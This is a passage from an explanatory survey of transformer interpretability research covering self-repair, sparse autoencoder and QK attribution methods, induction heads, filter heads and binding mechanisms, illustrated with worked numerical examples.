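Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, much less than expected. Other heads began copying the correct name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these replacement heads as backup name movers. Four of them already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others attended to both names or favoured the wrong one.

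Such compensation, often called self-repair, means that a small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a head does nothing. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this. Measuring a head's direct path to the logits avoids self-repair, because no later head can respond to the change. Patching a query still allows it, because the model recomputes everything after the receiver. Kamath and colleagues suspected the same effect in Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change a prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

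Redundancy also makes it hard to know when an account is complete. GPT-2 small kept 87% of its original logit difference when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated. But a complete circuit should also respond like the whole model when the same heads are ablated in both. A search for sets of heads that broke this rule found some that left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore explains the model's normal behaviour well, but explains its behaviour after such ablations much less well.

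### Explaining scores with features

Path patching identifies which head changes a query, but leaves researchers to work out what information the change contains. Sparse autoencoders are a way to find out. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σ_m f_m d_m + b + ε

Each direction d_m is called a feature, and f_m is its strength. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero at any one token. The bias b is the same for every token, and the error ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training reduces the squared error while penalising the total strength, which keeps the number of active features low. Researchers then try to label each feature from the texts in which it is strongest.

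Kissane and colleagues used this method to revise the account of the position signal, which Wang and colleagues had expected to consist mostly of the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on the averaged values of all the heads in a layer, before W_O, and removed features of layer 5 one at a time. Three of these features had a noticeable effect, and all three were active on repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or just after the word "and".

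They tested this idea without autoencoders by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name. The replacement outputs came from sentences with different names and with filler text at the start and between the two mentions. This changed every distance but kept the name on the same side of "and". The patch preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to a baseline of setting the outputs to zero. Replacements from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved only 43%. The position signal therefore depends largely on where the name is relative to "and".

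Kissane and colleagues explained what attention layers write, but not how the scores arise. Kamath and colleagues addressed the scores with a method called QK attribution. They train autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the states at the query position i and the key position j each become a sum of features, a bias and an error. Since the score before the softmax is a product of the two states, it expands into a sum over pairs:

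√d_k s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(i) f_n(j) d_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_n
 + Σ_m f_m(i) d_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (b + ε_j)
 + Σ_n f_n(j) (b + ε_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_n
 + (b + ε_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (b + ε_j)

The first line pairs every feature on the query side with every feature on the key side. The other lines contain all the terms that involve a bias or an error. The sum of all the terms equals the score exactly, apart from the scaling by √d_k. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features raised or lowered the score.

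In the hand-worked head, the query at position 3 and the key at position 2 have a dot product of 4. Suppose an autoencoder has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a bias of (0.2, 0.2). At position 3, it gives (1, 0) a strength of 1.5, leaving an error of (0.3, −0.2). At position 2, it gives (0, 1) a strength of 1.6, leaving an error of (−0.2, 0.2). The dot product then splits into these parts.

| | Key feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
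|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Query-side bias | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Query-side error | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The pair of features accounts for 2.4 of the score of 4, and terms that include an error account for 0.9. The key-side bias column adds up to 0.4, but it cancels in the softmax, as a learned key bias does, so its terms contribute to the score without affecting where the head attends.

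The method also explains each score separately, although attention depends on how the scores compare. If the dot product for position 1 were 6 instead of 2, the weight on position 2 would fall from 0.768 to 0.193, but every number in the table would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they can calculate attributions for every position but have to look by hand for the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Rotary embeddings are another complication because they add positional information that the residual stream does not contain, though Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to them.

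Researchers test an attribution by changing the strength of a feature only where selected heads compute their queries or keys, leaving the values alone. If the attribution is right, the attention pattern and the model's answer should both change. Researchers reported such effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks that included completing repeated names and answering multiple-choice questions.

All of this depends on having suitable features, and large error terms can hide the step that matters. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared autoencoders with features built from known facts about each sentence in the Mary and John task (the two names and their order). Using these features, they found that the queries of name mover 10.0 represented all three facts. The autoencoders also learned interpretable features,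 but these were less useful for controlling the model. The autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant properties, even when it was only slightly stronger, and to split a simple two-way property into many features with no clear meaning. A property may therefore be absent from a list of attributions because the autoencoder didn't learn it, even though the model represents it.

### Reading signals from the weights

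Another group of methods takes its directions from the model's weight matrices. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used singular value decomposition to split matrices into pieces that each read from one direction and write along another. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces. When they compared whole matrices, heads known to interact did not reliably stand out from random pairs. But when they compared individual pieces, one or two in each S-inhibition head matched what name mover 9.9 reads into its query far better than the rest did.

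Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-matching piece from a single head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with different multiples of one piece's output direction. Large multiples of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and large multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that the query can carry a position to avoid separately from any name. Merullo and colleagues found similarly compact signals for values, but not for the keys of induction heads.

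Patching a single direction can mislead, however. Suppose later layers read only the second entry of a two-number state, and the state is (1, 0) in one run and (−1, 0) in another. The runs differ only in the first entry, which doesn't affect the output. Patching just the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second run into the first changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output then changes because the patch has given the second entry a value it had in neither run. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the difference between the runs.

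Merullo and colleagues accounted for this problem, which they call a subspace illusion. Patching their inhibition directions between sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference, and the model switched to the other name 35% of the time. A large effect alone does not rule out an illusion. Better evidence against one is that the directions came from the weights instead of a search for large effects, and that in ordinary runs the heads' outputs along these directions have opposite signs depending on which name the heads inhibit.

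*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* combines this kind of decomposition with a measure that accounts for competition between positions. For a given head and pair of tokens, the method lists what each earlier component writes along each direction that the QK matrix reads. It then removes the most influential of these signals one by one until the attention weight after the softmax drops below a threshold. Because the weight depends on all the scores, a signal counts only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to the others. The method handles RoPE by applying the rotations to the states first.

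On the Mary and John task, it showed that GPT-2 small uses more than one circuit, and that the circuits fall into two groups according to whether the correct name comes first or second. Name mover 9.9 received very different query-side signals in the two groups. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a feature that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the final "to", and the name mover attended to the name whose key matched. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model both wrote and judged them, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the interpretability test. If this account is right, the name movers' keys contribute to the choice as well as their queries, which Wang and colleagues could not have seen because they did not patch the keys.

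## How do induction heads divide the work between query, key and value?

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in a text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small transformers in 2021, and they remain one of the clearest cases in which researchers can say what the query, key and value each contain. The query and value fit the lookup picture quite well, but the key does not, because it describes the token before its own.

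### The two-head mechanism

Suppose a model splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan", and has just read "Nathan waved. N". According to *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 predicts several possible continuations of "N" without other context, including "athan" and "ancy". If "Nathan" has already appeared, GPT-2 gives "athan" a much higher probability. Two heads in different layers are enough to produce this behaviour.

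1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "athan" then records two facts: the token here is "athan", and the token before it was "N".
2. The induction head, in the later layer, computes its query at the final "N" from the current token. It computes its keys from the records of previous tokens, so the query matches the key at "athan".
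3. The value at "athan" contains the identity of "athan" itself, and W_O converts this into a higher logit for "athan".

If a match adds 4 to the scaled score and everything else adds nothing, the final "N" distributes its attention as follows.

| Position | Token | Previous token, read by the key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | athan | N | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | waved | athan | 0 | 0.017 |
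| 4 | . | waved | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | N | . | 0 | 0.017 |

The first "N" matches the token at the query position, but it gets no more attention than the full stop. If the keys encoded their own tokens, the head would attend to the two "N"s and predict another "N".

The key and value at "athan" come from the same residual stream vector, but W_K and W_V read different parts of it. Write e_t for the embedding of token t, and W_O′ and W_V′ for the previous-token head's weights. If that head attends entirely to the preceding token, and nothing else in the earlier layer matters, the state at position j is

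x_j = e_t(j) + W_O′ W_V′ e_t(j−1)

If the query depends only on the current token a, the induction head's score for position j is then

√d_k s_j = e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_t(j) + e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ e_t(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at position j, and the second compares it with the token before j. In an induction head, the second term is large when the two tokens are the same. This is K-composition, since the earlier head's output reaches the later head through its key. An ordinary transformer with one layer cannot form induction heads because it has no earlier head to produce the second term.

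### Matching on stored positions instead

A model can also get from the second "N" to "athan" through Q-composition, in which the earlier head changes the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the two mechanisms step by step. In the "Nathan" example, they work as follows.

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
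| Earlier head attends | From "athan" to the first "N" | From the second "N" to the first |
| Earlier head copies | The token "N" | The position, 1 |
| Induction head's query | The current token is "N" | "N" occurred at position 1 |
| Induction head's key at "athan" | The previous token was "N" | This is position 2 |
| Induction head's value at "athan" | The token "athan" | The token "athan" |

In Q-composition, the QK circuit has to match position 1 with position 2. It can do this when positions are encoded as sines and cosines, because shifting a position by one rotates its encoding, and the weights can include that rotation. The key then encodes its own token's position but not the content of either token.

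The second mechanism, a simple form of Q-composition, requires position information in the residual stream, so that a value can copy it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position to the embeddings. But Wang and colleagues identified induction heads in GPT-2 small whose keys depend on the output of previous-token heads, so the two mechanisms may coexist in one family of models. RoPE does not put position into the residual stream, which rules out the second mechanism.

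Ji-An and colleagues also found that matching in GPT-2 small is less exact than either column shows. They gave the model a random sequence twice and examined head 5.1, its strongest induction head. On average, attention scores were higher within two positions of the current token's earlier occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before. Stored positions could produce this spread, because neighbouring positions have similar embeddings, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

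Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, have to build both the query and the key from neighbouring tokens. Every hidden token has the same embedding, so the current token cannot supply a useful query. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small masked diffusion models with one to three attention layers and no feedforward networks. In the models with two or more layers, some first-layer heads copied the token to the left and others copied the token to the right. Induction heads in the next layer compared the neighbours copied to the hidden position with those copied to other positions.

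Catruna and Radoi split the attention score into contributions from different components. The largest contribution, between 2.7 and 8.3 depending on the head, came from the same first-layer source on both the query and key sides. No other contribution reached 2.4. The value still copied the attended token, although in one representative head the copied token got the highest logit for only about a fifth of the vocabulary. The query's input therefore depends on the information available at that position, while the value's role stays much the same.

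### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers, typically with 12 heads each, and no feedforward networks. Their two-layer model formed several induction heads. To check that these heads were not relying on familiar word combinations, they showed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. If the current token had not appeared before, they attended to the first token in the sequence and contributed almost nothing.

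The weights supported the same account. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the OV circuit and the previous-token term of the QK circuit into tables over the vocabulary, then calculated their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens matches itself in the QK table or raises its own logits in the OV table. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive, as matching in the QK circuit and copying in the OV circuit would require. Elhage and colleagues caution that this isn't proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

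Olsson and colleagues extended the study to 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not trace the weights of models with feedforward networks in the same way, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They measured in-context learning, or how much earlier text improves a model's predictions, as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Over a short period early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms). Induction heads appeared in the same period, but neither change happened in one-layer models.

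The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of composition could form at the same time, especially in large models. Their ablations gave stronger evidence, but covered only the small models, which had up to six layers, and not the full-scale ones. In the small models without feedforward networks, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

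Another of their experiments tested the key directly. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

k_j′ = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number learned separately for each head, and σ converts it to a fraction between 0 and 1. The change gives a head information about the preceding token that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment did not change the queries or values, so the content of the keys seems to be what normally prevents a one-layer model from developing in-context learning.

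Later work has reproduced the basic pattern. On the artificial copying task in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads and induction heads specialised at the same point in training, just as the loss fell, and single-layer models failed at the task. Larger language models also have heads that behave this way. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head of Llama-3-8B gives to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads averaged 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

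### How much the simple account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the induction heads' effect the K-composition account explains, using a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no feedforward networks. They kept only the paths that should matter under this account and fed unrelated text into every other path to the induction heads. They compared the loss on each token with the original model's. On their scale, 100% means no difference, and 0% means the account does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

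| Input to the induction heads | Direct paths only | With other first-layer paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value, from the attended token | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query, from the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key, from the token before the attended one | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

In the middle column, the value and query get their token directly from the embedding, and the key gets its information only through the previous-token head. The last column lets the same tokens also reach the induction heads through any first-layer head. The value and query improved a lot, because several first-layer heads attend to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it, but the key barely improved. In that column, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also stopped the key from using anything earlier than the immediately preceding token, and they concluded that the earlier tokens were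 useful.

A correction by Elhage and colleagues is further evidence that the key contains more than "the previous token was N". Their original analysis suggested that the induction heads' keys depended on a single previous-token head. After fixing a software error, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple account is still roughly right about the query and value, at least in these small models.

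In the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, later heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a signal about position, so the value does not always end up as a prediction of the copied token.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to study induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen attention patterns had shown only that the answer came from the "Sally" token.

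The attributions showed that the heads gave higher scores to names, and especially to names of aunts and uncles. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle was active at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature there from only the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The values still contained the information needed to write "Sally", but the heads no longer retrieved it.

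This key is more abstract than the one in the "Nathan" example. It depends on the neighbouring word "Aunt", but it also represents "Sally" as a particular kind of name. The earlier stage is more selective too. Heads that carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally" wrote a feature meaning that the last token was "Aunt", as previous-token heads do. But their attention scores came mostly from a match between a first name on the query side and a title that precedes names on the key side. These heads may therefore attend to the previous token because of its content as well as its position. The analysis didn't include the effect of position, so it can't show how much each contributes.

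Given a prompt that introduces an aunt called Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two matches between the query at the final "Mary" and the key at the earlier "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", which is ordinary induction. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle was also active in both the query and the key, and matched itself. Pairings across the two matches, such as the "Mary" query feature with the aunt-or-uncle key feature, contributed little to the attention score.

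The missing cross terms show that the head keeps the two matches apart. Let m and u be the strengths of the "Mary" and aunt-or-uncle features in the query, and m′ and u′ the strengths of their counterparts in the key. If the head compared everything along one direction, the score would be

(m + u)(m′ + u′) = mm′ + uu′ + mu′ + um′

With two directions, the score can be just mm′ + uu′. Because the softmax exponentiates the score, adding terms multiplies their effects on attention. If each match adds 2, a token with one match gets about 7 times the weight of a token with none, and a token with both gets about 55 times. So the head can favour a token that meets both conditions without a separate mechanism for combining them. Kamath and colleagues describe even this as a great simplification, since several other pairs of features contributed to the same score.

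### Matching by rhyme

Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads that match more loosely. In translation, a head in layer 7 of their 13-billion-parameter model attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another head gave about 65% of its attention to the right earlier examples in a made-up classification task. The researchers suggested that such heads apply the usual mechanism to more abstract features, but they could not trace how.

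*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the matching key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The QK circuit therefore matched by rhyme and did not need an earlier occurrence of the same word. The OV circuit copied the attended token, making another line break more likely.

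Luger and colleagues found other heads that matched words with their translations or opposites, and aunts with uncles. Literal matching was common in early layers, and looser matching appeared in the middle layers. But the rhyme account is based on attributions for one pair of tokens, and the division may not hold for every loose induction head. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying. They suspected that later layers had to process its output before it became a prediction.

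Key features can also come from much further away than the previous token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia at the "a". These features contributed to the later head's score, so the tokens alone could not explain the attention.

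### Which earlier match does the head choose?

The simple mechanism cannot choose between several matches. In "Nathan waved. Nancy waved. N", both "athan" and "ancy" follow an "N". With the same scores as before, each gets a weight of 0.47, so the head supports both names equally. Real heads could use further context or prefer recent matches, but Kamath and colleagues did not investigate how position affects the choice. They point out that the same problem arises at the earlier stage, where a name should take its title from the nearest "Aunt" rather than one several sentences back.

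*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured such choices in Mistral-7B, which uses RoPE, as it read passages from novels. Longer matches attracted more attention. When only the current token matched, the token after the match got 1.7 times the attention that heads usually give at that distance. A two-token match raised this to 3.8 times, and a match of three or more tokens to 4.6 times. In one strong induction head, a second matching token raised it from 21 times to 176 times. Keys that record more than one preceding token would produce this effect, which fits the results from the two-layer models.

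But match length doesn't explain every choice. Oskin selected 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word and compared them with a rule that always picks the longest match. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence only about half the time. Oskin looked at cases where the heads' choice led to the model's prediction and the rule's did not. In almost 80% of these cases, the words before the chosen occurrence did not match the words before the current one at all. The heads chose the most recent occurrence in only 35–40% of these cases. In one case, they completed "to pay the" with "coach", from "to tell the coach" in the scene just before.

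Oskin concludes that these heads also choose by content, often favouring the same scene or person. The study did not ablate any heads or identify which features in the queries and keys determine their choices, so it does not explain how the heads choose. The low figures for the most recent occurrence do not rule out a preference for recency, because they come only from cases where the longest-match rule failed.

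## Does a query encode what the model is looking for?

In an induction head, the query mostly identifies the current token. It works as a search term only because each key records the token before it. A query would fit its name better if it described a kind of thing, such as a fruit, and the head attended to whatever in the text matched. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found queries like this in Llama-70B, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They also found that the model can do the same task in a way that relies much less on the query.

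### Heads that filter a list

In Sen Sharma and colleagues' basic task, the model is given a short list, such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", and has to find the fruit. At the last token before the answer, some heads in the middle layers attend mainly to "Peach". They call these filter heads. To test whether the query was responsible, they took a head's query at the last token of a source prompt, where the task was to find the fruit in one list, and patched it into a destination prompt, where the task was to find the vehicle in a different list that also contained a fruit.

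The head attended to the vehicle in the second list when it used its own query, but to the fruit when it used the patched query. The two lists have no items in common, so the patched query can't be matching a specific word from the first list. The patched query was saved before RoPE rotated it and still worked in its new place, which suggests that these heads depend little on position.

Redirecting one head's attention usually wasn't enough to change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. Patched alone, the strongest head raised the fruit's logit by 3.5 and the next strongest by 1.4. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for a set of heads to patch together. They gave each head h a switch m_h, which is 1 if the head gets the source query and 0 if it keeps its own:

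q_h ← m_h q_h(source) + (1 − m_h) q_h(destination)

They then trained all the switches at once to minimise

L = −logit(target) + (average logit of the other items) + λ Σ_h m_h

The target is the item in the destination list that answers the source question. The first two terms favour switches that make the model choose the target, and the last term penalises every switch that is on. With λ set to 0.02, training left 79 heads switched on, less than 2% of the total. Taken together, the selected heads attended to the target, even though the formula doesn't reward them for doing so.

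The researchers measured the effect with what they call a causality score, the proportion of cases in which patching all the selected heads makes the target the most probable item in the list. They tested each type of question on 512 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly without patching. The source answer, the destination answer and the target always differed from one another, so copying over the source answer would not count as a success.

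| What the question asks about | Causality score | Rise in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Category of object | 0.863 | 9.03 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 7.33 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 7.02 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 5.04 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.65 |

The team selected the heads using only questions about objects, yet the same heads worked almost as well for finding an actor in a list of people. An equal number of randomly chosen heads scored zero. The lower score for nationality may be due more to the keys than the queries. When the prompt began by telling the model to recall each person's nationality, the score rose from 0.504 to 0.625, probably because the names' states then contained more of the information that the query had to match. The heads scored near zero for rhyme, so they don't select by sound. Other heads may, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matched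 line endings in a poem.

The queries also transferred between languages. In Google's Gemma-27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai and patched them into prompts in each of the five languages. All 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Changing the list from a single line to bullet points made almost no difference.

Llama-70B also needs these heads to find an object. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% when the last token could attend through them only to the start of the text. Restricting 79 random heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.6%. But blocking the heads selected for counting the matching items, or for saying whether there were any, barely lowered accuracy on those tasks, so the model seems to have other ways of doing both.

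### The category or the answer?

Patching could succeed even if the query didn't encode a category. Suppose the answer to the source question is "plum" and the query encodes only that answer. It would still match "apple" better than "watch", so the head would seem to be looking for fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this possibility with source prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. The score was still 0.80, so the query must encode much of the question itself.

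Adding two queries gives further evidence. The team added a query for fruit to a query for vehicles, and patched the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. In 65% of cases the model chose the one item in the list that was either a fruit or a vehicle. This follows from how scores work, since

(q_fruit + q_vehicle) · k = q_fruit · k + q_vehicle · k

and a key that matches either query raises the total.

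In another test, the researchers kept the fruit query patched in and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, leaving their values in place. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, so the key in these heads describes its own token's meaning.

The queries contain more than the category, though. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same list position as the answer in the source prompt. Averaging the query over several versions of the source prompt, with the answer at different positions, removed some of this position information and raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. Queries from prompts that asked for the first or last item of a kind transferred poorly to other tasks, although patching worked well within each task. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that those queries mix the category with details of the task.

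### When the question comes first

All these results come from prompts with the question after the list. If the question comes first, Llama-70B is just as accurate, at 99.3%, but patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect. Gemma-27B's scores depend heavily on the order in each prompt.

| Source of the query | Patched into a prompt with the question last | Patched into a prompt with the question first |
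|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Prompt with the question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The causal mask explains why order could matter. When the list comes first, the model processes "Peach" before it has seen the question, so it can't record whether a peach matches the question and has to wait until the end to compare them. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads the list and mark the ones that match. Programmers call the first approach lazy evaluation, because the calculation is done only when its result is needed, and the second eager evaluation, because it is done in advance.

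Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for such marks by removing them. They replaced the residual stream at each item with the states the same word had in a neutral text with no question about it. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last.

They also moved a mark to the wrong item. One example, from Sen Sharma and colleagues' conference slides, uses the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". They took the states for "Monkey" from a prompt that asked for an animal, and the states for each other item from a prompt that asked for a category it didn't belong to, so only "Monkey" should have carried a mark. When the question came first, the model consistently chose the marked item, whatever the prompt asked for, but moving the mark had no effect when the question came last. In the full experiment, they also replaced the states at the last two tokens, one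 layer at a time, and the model chose the marked item only when they did this in an early layer. In late layers, this replacement brought over an answer that the model had already chosen.

Once an item carries a mark, a head can find it with the same query for every question, because the comparison already happened in the item's residual stream. The item's key would then have to reflect the mark. The experiments fit this account but don't fully establish it, because they replaced whole residual stream states and so changed the values along with the keys. The marks also don't completely replace filter heads. In Llama-70B, queries from question-first prompts still scored 0.398 when patched into question-last ones, so they contain some information about the category even when the model relies mostly on marks.

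Whether a query encodes what the model is looking for can therefore depend on the order of two sentences in the prompt. For the same heads in the same model, the evidence that it does is clear in one order and weak in the other.

### Finding the part of the query that matters

Patching a whole query shows that it contains the category, but not which part of the query holds it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the directions that a head uses to match a particular property. The method needs a large set of queries and keys, but doesn't require training an autoencoder or any other model.

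1. Collect queries and keys from many prompts, and sort the pairs by whether they match on the property of interest. Keep everything else as similar as possible between the two groups.
2. For each pair, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key. This gives a table, written q kᵀ. Average the tables within each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

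4. Split ΔC by singular value decomposition into simple pieces, each pairing one direction u_r for queries with one direction v_r for keys:

ΔC = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

5. Count how many pieces it takes to account for 99% of the sum of the squared strengths σ_r². Lee and colleagues use this count as the rank of the property, or the number of dimensions that the head uses to match it.

The subtraction removes anything that queries and keys share for other reasons. Suppose each query and each key has two entries, each either 1 or −1. The first stands for category, and the second for whether a word is singular or plural. The two entries are independent, and the second matches in three out of four query-key pairs, whether or not the categories match.

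| Query entry × key entry | Average when categories match | Average when they don't | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category × category | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Category × number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number × category | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number × number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only one entry of ΔC is nonzero, so category has rank 1, and its direction lies along the first entry of both the query and the key.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads they trained on artificial data, where they knew how many dimensions each property had. The method recovered the correct numbers when the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When the head had too few, it encoded properties in shared directions, and the method could no longer count their dimensions correctly. Nobody knows how often heads in large language models have too few dimensions for the properties they encode.

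Next they applied it to filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B, using 2,000 prompts. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1, although the head's queries have 128 entries. This is partly a result of the method, because every prompt behind the table for fruit asks for fruit, so the query should be much the same each time. ΔC is then close to that query multiplied by the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of everything else, and any such product has rank 1.

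Changing the keys gives a better test. Lee and colleagues took two items from different categories and exchanged only the parts of their keys that lie along the five category directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that span this part of the key space, the new key for item a is

k_a′ = k_a + V Vᵀ (k_b − k_a)

and the same formula with a and b exchanged gives the new key for item b. The swap moved much of the head's attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping five random directions did. It didn't move all of it, so the head must also use something outside these five directions. In the small artificial heads, the equivalent swap had moved everything.

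### Which box is the jam in?

To answer some questions, a model must use a link between two items instead of a category. For example, if a text says that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, a model asked where the jam is must find the box paired with "jam". Researchers call this binding. According to Lee and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt were the first to suggest, in 2023, that models tag the members of each pair with a shared label. Later studies suggested that the label is the pair's position in the list. If so, the model determines that the jam is in the second pair and then looks for the second box.

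In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that place in the list is reliable only for short lists. They ran a model on two prompts and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. In the original prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The model's answer after the copying shows what the copied state contains.

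| Information in the copied state | Answer it gives in the original list |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with Ann in it | ale |
| The answer "pie" itself | pie |

When the list had 20 groups of items, a group's place in the list was enough to determine the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, place accounted for about 20% of the model's choices, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the patch indicated. The model relied more on the other two kinds of information there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A simple combination of all three kinds of information reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

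In the third row of the table, the model looks for an answer it has already identified, which may seem odd. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain this by the causal mask. Suppose the text states that Tim loves tea and the question is who loves tea. The state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so a search for the person paired with tea would find nothing there. The model therefore has to work out that the answer is Tim in an earlier step, then find the name and retrieve it in a later one.

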